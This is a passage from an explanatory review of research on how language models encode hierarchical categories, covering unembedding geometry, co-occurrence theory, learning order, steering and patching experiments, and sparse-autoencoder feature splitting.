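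3. Find the direction along which the category's words have a high average and a small spread. It is proportional to Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w), where E(g_w) is the average of their vectors and Cov(g_w) their covariance.
4. Give the vector a length equal to the words' average projection onto that direction.

The second step matters because, as Hong shows, the training loss does not determine the angles between vectors, so whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues choose whitening because they expect it to make the directions of independent concepts, such as a character's sex and the language of the text, perpendicular. The third step is a variant of linear discriminant analysis.

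### Why the step to "bird" should be perpendicular

Suppose perfect vectors exist for "animal" and "bird". The table shows their inner products with the vectors for three words, where b_animal and b_bird are positive constants.

| Word | With ℓ_animal | With ℓ_bird | With ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | b_animal | b_bird | b_bird − b_animal |
| trout | b_animal | 0 | −b_animal |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 0 |

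The last column describes the step from "animal" to "bird". Adding this step makes birds more likely relative to other animals. But the animal vector must not affect the choice between birds and other animals, so in the whitened space the two should be perpendicular:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The bird vector is then the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it, just as (3, 4) is (3, 0) plus (0, 4). The mammal vector is the same animal vector plus a different perpendicular vector. Moving from "bird" to "mammal" therefore changes the kind of animal without changing how likely the word is to be an animal. The same argument applies further down the tree, so the step from "organism" to "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".

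### Results on WordNet categories

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's Gemma 2B, using the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in its vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections onto that vector close to those of the first group, while random words had projections near zero. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out words' projections also fell to near zero. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, as predicted. Results for nouns in Llama 3 8B were similar.

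They also calculated how adding the difference between two broad categories to the model's final vector changes its predictions. The log-odds between the broad categories should rise, while those between two subcategories of one of them should stay the same. The table gives averages and standard deviations over all pairs of words.

| Direction added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast that should not change | Change in that contrast |
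|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual pairs of words vary considerably. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3.4. The test also processes no text. The change in log-odds depends only on the unembedding, so these figures are another way of describing how its vectors are arranged. They do not show that earlier layers use the categories.

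### How much of the pattern is automatic

Some of the right angles would appear even if the categories meant nothing. Suppose "owl" and "teapot" have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and an arbitrary category contains only these two words. If we use plain averages as category vectors, the category's vector is (owl + teapot)/2. The step to a subcategory containing only "owl" is (owl − teapot)/2. Their inner product is

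(‖owl‖² − ‖teapot‖²) / 4 = 0.

The right angle arises because the parent's average includes the subcategory's word. Park and colleagues derive a more general version of this result in an appendix.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the objection by using the same method to find similar right angles for categories of random objects, and even for a random, untrained unembedding. If a space has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, and the predicted right angles then hold for any made-up hierarchy. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so whitening cannot do this exactly. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero.

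The essay also objects that the vectors for joy and sadness are perpendicular, although the two are opposites. This objection is weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect the vectors to point in opposite directions when both words name emotions and writers use them in similar contexts.

The conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes several controls, some more informative than others. In one, the researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero, as it would with almost any vectors. For example, if the child c and the false parent p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The control therefore shows only that a child has something in common with its true parent, which the overlap between their word lists would already produce.

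In a better control, the researchers reduced that overlap by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved away from zero, to roughly −0.2 for many categories, but with the real vectors it stayed near zero. So the words in a real category must share something beyond appearing on the same lists.

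The similarity between sibling categories is even better evidence. The word lists for birds and mammals have almost no words in common, yet their category vectors have a substantial cosine similarity. After shuffling, sibling vectors are nearly perpendicular, so neither whitening nor overlapping word lists can explain this similarity.

There is good evidence that the unembedding reflects the WordNet hierarchy, but the right angles depend heavily on the method. They disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them.

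A tree may also be too simple, because WordNet gives some concepts more than one parent. Park and colleagues keep only one parent for each. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) allows a concept to fall under several others at once. It estimates directions for attributes, then treats one concept as a subcategory of another if it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. For animals in a Llama model, the inferred relations matched WordNet's with an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of inferred relations that are correct with the share of true relations found.) The method also returned "avian" as a concept covering both "sparrow" and "robin".

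### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues derive their geometry from what category vectors should be able to do. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation based on how often words appear near each other.

They measure this with a normalised co-occurrence matrix,

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

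Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they occurred independently. An entry is 0 when two words co-occur as often as they would by chance. If they co-occur twice as often, the entry is (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

The matrix M* is closely related to word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. With a simplified training loss, word2vec learns vectors whose inner products match the entries of M* as closely as possible. When the vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry, they capture only the strongest patterns in the matrix, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the principal components of the word vectors, and each eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary along its component.

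Nava and Wyart assume that words closer together in the WordNet tree co-occur more often. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving more weight to closer pairs. The average entry of M* fell with distance in the tree, roughly following the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · d).

| Steps apart in the tree | f(d) | Corresponding co-occurrence, relative to chance |
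|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same word) | 1.967 | About 120 times |
| 1 (bird and animal) | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 (bird and fish) | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 (bird and plant) | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 (bird and tree) | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

These are averages, and individual pairs can differ greatly from them. For example, owls and mice often appear together in text because owls eat mice, a relationship unrelated to the category tree.

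### The organism tree, worked through

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal". "Plant" divides into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If the entries of M* follow the fitted curve exactly, we can calculate the principal components by hand.

An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The factor is the eigenvalue. The flower/tree split assigns +1 to "flower", −1 to "tree" and 0 to the rest. After multiplication, the value at "flower" is

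f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80,

and the value at "tree" is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so their contributions cancel and the value stays at 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80, and by symmetry the bird/fish split has the same one.

The plant/animal split assigns x to "plant" and y to both "flower" and "tree", with −x and −y for the corresponding words on the animal side. "Organism" gets 0. Multiplication gives

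- at "plant": x[f(0) − f(2)] + 2y[f(1) − f(3)] = 1.80x + 1.05y
- at "flower": x[f(1) − f(3)] + y[f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] = 0.52x + 2.11y

For an eigenvector, these must equal λx and λy. The two solutions are λ = 2.71 and λ = 1.20. The first has y = 0.87x, so "plant", "flower" and "tree" are all on one side and "animal", "bird" and "fish" on the other.

The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because several words on each side add to the contrast. For example, "plant" and "tree" both co-occur with "flower" more than the animal words do. The flower/tree split has only one word on each side. The same calculation for the remaining components gives the full list.

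| Eigenvalue | What the component separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words are on the same side |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |
| 1.73 | More general words from the four most specific ones |
| 1.20 | Plant, bird and fish from animal, flower and tree |
| 1.06 | Plant and animal from the other five words |

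Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits come in the same order for any co-occurrence curve that is positive and falls with distance, as long as the tree is perfectly regular. The leading split of a larger subtree then has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller subtree's leading split.

The splits show which words belong to the same branch, but not which word is more general. "Plant" and "flower" are on the same side of the plant/animal split, and the distance between them is the same in both directions. In this example, the contrast between general and specific words first appears in the fifth component. A model that represents the leading splits therefore represents the branches of the hierarchy, but not necessarily the direction of the "is-a" relation. Park and colleagues' method does not recover the direction either, because their word lists already specify which category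 contains which.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each word that could serve as the root. They used only words that match a single Gemma token, and assigned each one a single meaning. For each tree, they compared the leading components of the word vectors with those that the fitted curve predicts. The score is

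(1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²,

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the top k components from the data and from the theory. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and about k/15 if they are unrelated. Comparing sets of components avoids a problem with ties. Because the flower/tree and bird/fish splits have equal eigenvalues, real data can mix them in any proportion.

The word2vec vectors matched the theory much better than vectors with shuffled labels did, and so did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, with or without whitening. Both also matched better than a stricter control that kept the same vectors in each tree and shuffled only their positions. Trees of 15 words could be built under only 21 roots, but a further test with seven-word trees covered 144 roots. Most of these again matched the theory better than the stricter control did.

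Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the Wikipedia matrix instead of training a model, so the result is a less independent test of the theory than it sounds. It shows that real co-occurrence resembles the idealised tree closely enough for the pattern to still appear. Gemma is the more demanding test, because its developers trained it on next-token prediction and the theory uses nothing from the model.

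The researchers then applied Park and colleagues' method to artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The steps from parents to children were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, and using random parents again moved the cosine away from zero. The random-parent control is weak, so this agreement alone would not prove much. Together with the match between components, it is good evidence that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry Park and colleagues found.

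Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. This goes slightly too far, because they show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry, not that it produced the geometry during Gemma's training. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of how transformers learn it.

### A hierarchy without layers

Word2vec vectors separate plants from animals before they separate flowers from trees, even though word2vec has no stack of layers and is not trained to predict the next token. The same geometry in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model's depth built the hierarchy, or that next-token prediction is especially good at revealing it. Any method that captures the main patterns of word co-occurrence should produce a similar geometry.

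The unembedding vectors are also unlikely to show what successive layers contribute, because they are the same in every sentence. Training adjusts them along with the layers, so the layers may influence them, but Park and colleagues' analysis cannot isolate that influence. Their whitening method applies only to the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers an open question.

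Nava and Wyart briefly checked the intermediate layers by giving Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal" and comparing the vectors halfway through each network with the theory's predictions. The match was better than in the controls, but much weaker than for the unembedding. Isolated words may be a poor test of layers that normally process whole sentences. Studies of category relations in intermediate layers have used other methods.

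### Broad distinctions first

A network may also learn the components with the largest eigenvalues first. This idea began in psychology, with the observation that young children tend to distinguish living from non-living things before making finer distinctions within those groups. In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published a mathematical theory of why neural networks learn in the same order.

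Their theory describes deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them. The training data link items to properties, such as a canary to "can fly". A singular value decomposition splits this table of links into components, each of which contrasts some items and properties with others. The singular value σ measures a component's strength in the data. If a is its strength in a network with two layers of weights, learning roughly follows

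da/dt ∝ a(σ − a).

A component that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at σ. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/σ, so stronger components appear earlier. The layers help produce these distinct stages, but no layer is reserved for either broad or narrow categories.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply this theory to next-token prediction. Their table has a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract each column's average from the entries in that column.

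A small invented example shows why broad distinctions are learned before narrow ones. The vocabulary is "owl", "trout", "oak" and "rose". "The organism that moves is" can precede either animal, and "The organism that grows roots is" can precede either plant. Each word also has one context of its own, such as "The organism that has feathers is" for "owl". The component that separates animals from plants has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73. The components that separate owl from trout and oak from rose each have a singular value of 1. By the 1/σ rule, the broad distinction takes about 58% as long to learn as the narrow ones.

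Broad categories usually come first because they affect more contexts, but a narrow distinction can come before them if it affects enough contexts. Suppose that "owl" and "trout" each have six contexts of their own instead of one. The singular value for owl against trout rises to √6, or 2.45, while the value for animals against plants rises only to √5.5, or 2.35, so the narrow distinction now comes first.

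Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences like these. After 20 passes through the data, it had learned to tell animals from plants. Finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200. In another experiment, each context had only one possible next word, and two of the four words followed many more contexts than the other two. The model learned to separate the two frequent words first, as the theory predicts, although they were no broader than the others.

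The hierarchy is less clear in natural text. The researchers reduced two text collections to 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts each, and found that individual components usually had no clear meaning. Combinations of the top five to seven components corresponded to recognisable groups, but these were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions, with a few others such as months and numbers. The strongest patterns in these small samples were therefore not the top branches of a taxonomy. Richer groups of meanings appeared in GPT-2, but that analysis used a fully trained model, so it cannot show the order in which the model learned them.

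The timing result also depends on two simplifications. The analysis uses a squared error instead of the usual next-token loss, and it assumes that the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma 2B's vectors have fewer than one entry for every hundred tokens in its vocabulary.

If the theory is right, learners tend to pick up broad categories before narrower ones. They discover part-whole hierarchies in the opposite direction, from the smallest units upwards. The two results are compatible because in both cases training picks up the strongest statistical signal first. That signal comes from broad categories in one kind of data and from short phrases in the other.

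### A test on a very small transformer

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland tested the 2019 theory on a one-layer transformer with one attention head. They trained it on 92 short sentences, each combining one of eight plants and animals with a relation and a property, such as "robin can fly". Since "robin can" has three equally common endings, the best possible model gives each a probability of one third.

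The transformer learned in two phases. It first used only the relation, learning that "can" precedes words like "grow" and "fly" rather than "wings". It then began to use the item as well. Information about the relation reaches the output by a short route through two weight matrices, while information about the item passes through attention and four matrices. A simplified model that kept only the essential parts of these routes reproduced the learning curves.

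Jones and McClelland conclude that the structure of the training data predicts how the model develops. In their study, the model, like children, learns broad distinctions before narrow ones and temporarily overgeneralises, as when a child assumes that every animal has legs.

This is good evidence that the theory extends from linear networks to at least one transformer trained on predicting the next word. But the sentences came from a hand-built hierarchy of living things, so the experiment cannot show how strongly training on ordinary text leads to the same order of learning. Jones and McClelland also compared the similarities among the eight items in their model with those in ten large language models, and found an average correlation of 0.73. That suggests the small model ends up with a realistic arrangement of these words, but it does not show the order in which the large models learned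 it.

### Contexts that never repeat

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's explanation depends on different contexts sharing next words. In real training text, a long context rarely occurs twice, so it usually has only one recorded next word. In the four-word example, removing the two shared contexts makes all the singular values equal to 1. The table then has no information about the difference between animals and plants, and the theory gives no reason to expect a network to learn it.

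A follow-up, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), addresses this problem. It points out that language models do learn such classes. After "Mary broke the", for example, they represent the likelihood that the next word will be a rigid, inanimate object of medium size. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Co-occurence*, describes an experiment in which inputs shared hidden attributes but each had its own label, so the labels did not indicate which inputs were similar. Early in training, the network's vectors still formed groups by shared attribute. With enough capacity and training time, the groups dissolved and all the vectors became equally far apart, as theories of fully trained classifiers predict.

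A likely reason for the early groups is that similar inputs pass through the same weights, so the network represents them similarly until training separates them. The original theory leaves this out because it gives each context its own freely adjustable vector. The follow-up proposes a preliminary correction.

Large language models may never reach the stage where the groups disappear, because they cannot memorise every context in their training text. If so, some of their category structure may come from what the contexts have in common, as well as from which words follow them. Neither version of the paper claims to have shown this for a large model.

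## Whether models use the category relations that can be read from them

The geometry of the unembedding reflects category relations but does not show whether a model uses them when it processes text. To test this, Sakata and colleagues read and changed category information in the intermediate layers of four models, using hierarchies of organisms, persons, organisations, research topics and places.

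### A linear map from child to parent

Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), extends a 2024 technique by David Chanin, Anthony Hunter and Oana-Maria Camburu. It assumes that the step from a concept to its parent is roughly linear:

o ≈ W s + b.

Here s is the model's vector for the child, such as "panther", and o is its vector for the parent, such as "Carnivora", in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, s comes from layer 12 and o from layer 21. The researchers fit the matrix W and the vector b using only eight examples.

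Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction in the space of child vectors:

v = W†(o − b).

The pseudo-inverse W† undoes W as far as possible. The researchers keep only its strongest dimensions (160 of 4,096 in this model) and average the results for each parent.

Accuracy is the share of new children for which these directions pick out the correct parent. To measure causality, the researchers pushed the child's vector away from its own parent and towards another, then counted how often the model named the new parent. They used only relations that the model had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice question, so low accuracy means the method missed relations that the model can identify.

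In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE averaged 0.75 for accuracy and 0.56 for causality across the five domains. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, averaged 0.56 and 0.35. A random push of the same length changed the answer to the intended parent 0.1% of the time, and at most 1.4% of the time in any of the four models. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, but this is a weak control because a random push has little chance of producing one particular category name. The comparison with the classifier is more informative because the classifier's directions also come from real categories.

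The push normally applies to all layers. When Sakata and colleagues restricted it to layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, it still worked 40% of the time. In layers 12 to 21 it worked 4% of the time, and in layers 21 to 30 almost never. The parent is easy to read at layer 12, but changing it at that layer or later has little effect. By then, the model has probably copied what it needs from the child's name to the position where it writes the answer.

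### The gap in Qwen3 14B

Qwen3 14B had the lowest causality of the four models. Sakata and colleagues suggest that it may not linearly encode the information it uses to predict the parent. However, the result depends heavily on how the prompt asks for the parent. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions that listed the possible parents. A second version used a series of statements of the form "X is a Y" ("X is part of Y" for places), with the last one left unfinished. The table shows the averages over the five domains.

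| Model | Multiple choice: accuracy (%) | Multiple choice: causality (%) | Plain statements: accuracy (%) | Plain statements: causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 57 | 83 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 56 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81 | 47 | 82 | 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 35 | 84 | 62 |

Linear directions steered Qwen3 14B most of the time when the prompts were plain statements. For organisms, causality rose from 12% to 47%. The model therefore uses linearly encoded information about parents, at least for some prompts. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be harder to steer because the model can compare the child with every listed option, and other information it has about the child may outweigh the steering.

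Qwen3 14B still has the lowest causality, even though it has the highest accuracy with plain statements. The method may explain part of this gap. For organisms, a cruder direction based on averaging steered the model better than LHE did (54% against 47%), so a direction that works well for reading a category is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

### Separate directions for separate domains

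LHE worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 to 5,120 in the models' vectors. When Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains steering almost never worked. The dimensions involved in steering also overlapped less between domains than within them. These models do not seem to apply one general "is-a" operation across domains.

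In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues fitted a linear map for each of 47 relations and applied every map to the subjects of all the others. Many maps worked on relations they had not been fitted to, sometimes with a score above 0.7. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a personal characteristic overlapped because they all extract gender. They conclude that such maps extract broad properties and do not represent distinct relations. A map from animals to their parent categories may similarly extract whatever properties separate carnivores from primates, without representing the relation between a category and its members.

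The domains may still share a shape. When Sakata and colleagues plotted the parent directions, those from the same branch, such as places in Africa, tended to cluster, and differences within a branch often reflected depth in the tree. They also compared the domains with a topological method, which records how clusters merge and loops form as balls drawn around the points grow. Distances between these records were typically 0.3 to 2.5 for pairs of hierarchical domains, but around 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text collections.

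A difference in processing weakens this comparison. The points for the hierarchical domains had been passed through the low-rank inverse map and averaged by parent, whereas the ordinary nouns were raw vectors from the model. Some of the shared shape could come from that processing. A fairer baseline would apply the same steps to arbitrary groups of nouns.

### Changing the parent and asking about the grandparent

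If a model represents a connected hierarchy, moving a concept to a new parent should also change its higher ancestors, but only where the new parent's ancestors differ from the old parent's. Sakata and colleagues tested this by pushing a concept towards a new direct parent and then asking the model for the concept's ancestor at each level separately. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model which level to give.

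For example, moving Bukit Panjang from Singapore to the Philippines should change its country but keep its region as Southeast Asia. Moving Salman Pak from Iraq to Singapore should change its region from Western Asia to Southeast Asia but keep its continent the same. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B at the two lowest levels.

| Domain | Same grandparent: parent changed (%) | Same grandparent: grandparent kept (%) | Different grandparent: parent changed (%) | Different grandparent: grandparent changed (%) |
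|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 85 | 96 | 84 | 98 |
| Organisations | 65 | 100 | 17 | 78 |
| Persons | 64 | 96 | 4 | 71 |
| Places | 42 | 85 | 32 | 55 |
| Research topics | 8 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The results for organisms are almost what a connected hierarchy would produce, but the results for persons are not. When the new parent belonged to a different branch, the model gave the new grandparent 71% of the time but the new parent only 4% of the time, so it cannot usually have worked out the grandparent from the parent. The direction for the new parent probably carries information about the whole branch, which is enough to change the broad category but too vague to settle the narrow one. That would fit both the clustering by branch and the finding that linear maps read broad properties.

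Within the same branch, the model gave the intended narrow group 64% of the time. The result therefore cannot be explained only by the fact that choosing correctly among 6 broad groups of persons is easier than among 33 narrower ones.

The "kept" columns are a weak test, because an edit that does nothing keeps every grandparent. For research topics, the grandparent stayed the same 80% of the time, but the parent changed only 8% of the time. The samples for organisms, persons and organisations were small (28 to 55 items each). The good result for organisms does not hold in every model. With a different grandparent, the parent changed 61% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B, 47% in Qwen3 8B and 2% in Qwen3 14B, although the grandparent changed at least 80% of the time in all three.

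So the edits often have the right effect on a broad category, which would not obviously happen if the model had entirely separate entries for "owl", "bird" and "animal". But a model could produce this result by storing several levels side by side in the child's vector, without deriving each level from the one below.

### Patching nouns to compare layers

*Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) uses activation patching to find out whether specific and general concepts are located in different layers. It tests six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on animals, food and trees.

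Each test uses two prompts. The source prompt is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the target prompt is "The color of a cherry is". For each layer ℓ, the researchers replace the vector at "cherry" with the one at "turmeric". The effect is the change in the score of "yellow" before the softmax:

Δ(ℓ) = z(yellow, patched) − z(yellow, original).

They score each noun by averaging the layer numbers of the five layers with the largest effects, weighting layer ℓ in proportion to e^Δ(ℓ). This adapts the centre of gravity that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT. If the effects in layers 3 to 7 were 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the noun's score would be about 4.6. A concept's score is the average over its nouns. The table shows how often a specific concept had a lower score than the more general concept directly above it.

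| Model | Animals (%) | Food (%) | Trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

Twelve of the 18 results lie between 61% and 78%. We would expect about 50% if generality had nothing to do with layers, and close to 100% if every model built general concepts out of specific ones from layer to layer. The results suggest a tendency in that direction, with large differences between models.

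In Llama 2, only 10 of the 45 specific concepts for trees (22%) came first, which is a clear reversal of the effect. Almeida and colleagues suggest that trees may be an outlier because their hierarchy is flatter than the others. But Gemma 2 9B had its strongest result, 89%, on the same trees, so flatness alone cannot explain the reversal.

Part of the variation may come from overlap between the comparisons. The 45 comparisons for trees involve only six general concepts, each compared with all the concepts directly below it. If one general concept happens to get a high score, every comparison in its group is likely to come out the same way. The study's binomial test treats these comparisons as independent, so it probably overstates statistical significance.

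The researchers also patched attention heads one at a time. The expected order was statistically significant in only 6 of the 18 combinations of model and category, and it never appeared for trees in Mistral. They infer that concepts are spread over several heads. That is plausible, but patching one head leaves the rest of the original noun's representation in place, and they acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect.

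### What the layer score measures

In the turmeric prompts, the model has to name a colour and never has to say what kind of thing turmeric is. A large effect in layer 5 shows that the vector there can make the model answer "yellow", but not that the layer stores the concept of turmeric or how general that concept is.

Patching a very early layer is also almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, since the remaining layers can then retrieve the colour. Patching a late layer has little effect if the model has already moved the colour to the end of the sentence. The score may therefore mark the layers at which the noun's vector can still influence the answer. The results in Llama 3.1 8B fit this reading, since pushes restricted to early layers worked and pushes restricted to later layers failed.

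Another problem is that the source prompt contains the word "yellow". Attention can copy that word into the vector at "turmeric", so the patch might transfer something the model has just read instead of something it knows about the spice. A different prompt avoids this flaw by describing a bagel as a round bread with a hole, without including the expected answer, "brown".

General nouns may also behave differently because their properties are less definite. Turmeric has a typical colour, for example, but a beverage doesn't. If the answer for a general noun depends more on context, the noun's effect could peak in different layers for reasons unrelated to its place in a hierarchy.

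Word frequency also partly explains the order. Almeida and colleagues tested this for animals and food using the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. Frequency was significantly related to the order in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and category. In four of these six, the specific concepts that came after their general concept were more frequent than those that came before it. General words are often more common than specific ones, so if common words tend to come later, frequency alone would place many specific concepts before their general concepts.

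The researchers used Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to arrange the nouns into hierarchies and write the prompts. They preferred its arrangement to WordNet's, which places "yolk" directly under "food". One person checked the data and corrected fewer than 4% of the answers. Mistakes in the arrangement would mostly pull the results towards 50%, so they are unlikely to have created the trend.

A better test would measure category membership at several levels. Researchers could patch the vector for "owl" into a sentence about a trout and measure in which layers the model's answer changes from "fish" to "bird". For a swap at a higher level, the answers would be "animal" and "plant". They could also match the nouns for frequency. Almeida and colleagues propose extending their tests to models of 70 billion parameters or more. The 80-layer Llama in Bogdan's study had a peak that a smaller related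 model lacked, so an order found in small models may not hold in larger ones.

### Passing properties on through a category

Another test of whether a model uses categories is whether they affect its inferences. If dogs have some newly discovered hormone, corgis presumably have it too. The benchmark *TAXI* (2024) applies this idea to methods for editing a model's knowledge. After an edit that reclassifies pit bulls as cats, the model's answers about whether they bark should also change, which is a stricter requirement than giving the right category name.

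Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, 2024) tested whether language models extend invented properties from a category to its subcategories. For example, they told a model that dogs are "daxable" and asked whether corgis are too. The four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

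Members of a category usually resemble each other, so the effects of category and similarity are hard to separate. The pairs therefore included similar things from outside the category. A bee, for example, is closer to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82) on a measure based on human judgements. The models were more likely to extend a property to a member than to a non-member, but their tendency to answer "yes" also correlated with similarity (0.59 to 0.68).

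Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the internal vectors that causes these answers, using a method that learns which subspace to swap between two prompts. The subspaces they found reflected both category membership and similarity. This is causal evidence that models use category-related information, but it does not separate the use of a taxonomy from the use of similarity. The same doubt applies to the LHE pushes, since moving an animal's vector towards "bird" may also make it more similar to typical birds.

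Researchers can control both factors by inventing the hierarchy. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) built its categories from eight made-up entities at the ends of a three-level binary tree. Entities on the same branch shared made-up properties. The researchers stated these properties in ordinary sentences that never named the categories, then mixed the sentences into the continued next-token training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, where they made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

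One entity also had a property that the text never gave to its closest sibling. After training, the models assigned this property a higher probability for the sibling than they assigned to properties of entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text. Since the entities' names had no prior meaning, the shared properties must have caused the models to generalise along the tree. This is unusually direct evidence that next-token prediction can teach category structure that no sentence states.

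The tree was also present in the vectors. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, clustering the entities' vectors at layer 8 of 16 recovered the tree perfectly after the new training but failed before it. The researchers did not alter these vectors, so they cannot show that the clusters produce the generalisation.

The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of new text. This held across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Larger Pythia models also memorised the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can quickly store each fact separately benefits less from grouping the entities. Longer ordinary training beforehand generally strengthened the generalisation. Because large models usually train on far more text, the result does not imply that they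 make less use of categories.

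## What sparse autoencoder features show about broad and narrow concepts

Probes, edits and patches all depend on categories that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't, so it might uncover broad and narrow concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, SAE training can hide a hierarchy that exists in the model, or make one seem to exist when the model has none.

### How one feature becomes several

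An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a model's vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Many recent SAEs drop that penalty and keep only the k strongest features at each token, a method called TopK.

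The size of the dictionary, which researchers choose, affects which concepts appear in it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. It also described feature splitting, in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, separate features for full stops, commas and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation. The larger dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, although the direction of each narrow feature still includes the general concept.

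We can get a tree from almost any data by dividing them first into a few groups and then into many, so linking the broad features of a small dictionary to the narrow ones of a larger dictionary doesn't show that the model itself has such a taxonomy. Hierarchical topic models have the same weakness.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours gaps

Splitting is often incomplete. A broad feature may remain in the larger dictionary but fail to activate in some cases that narrower features now cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that a sparsity penalty encourages it.

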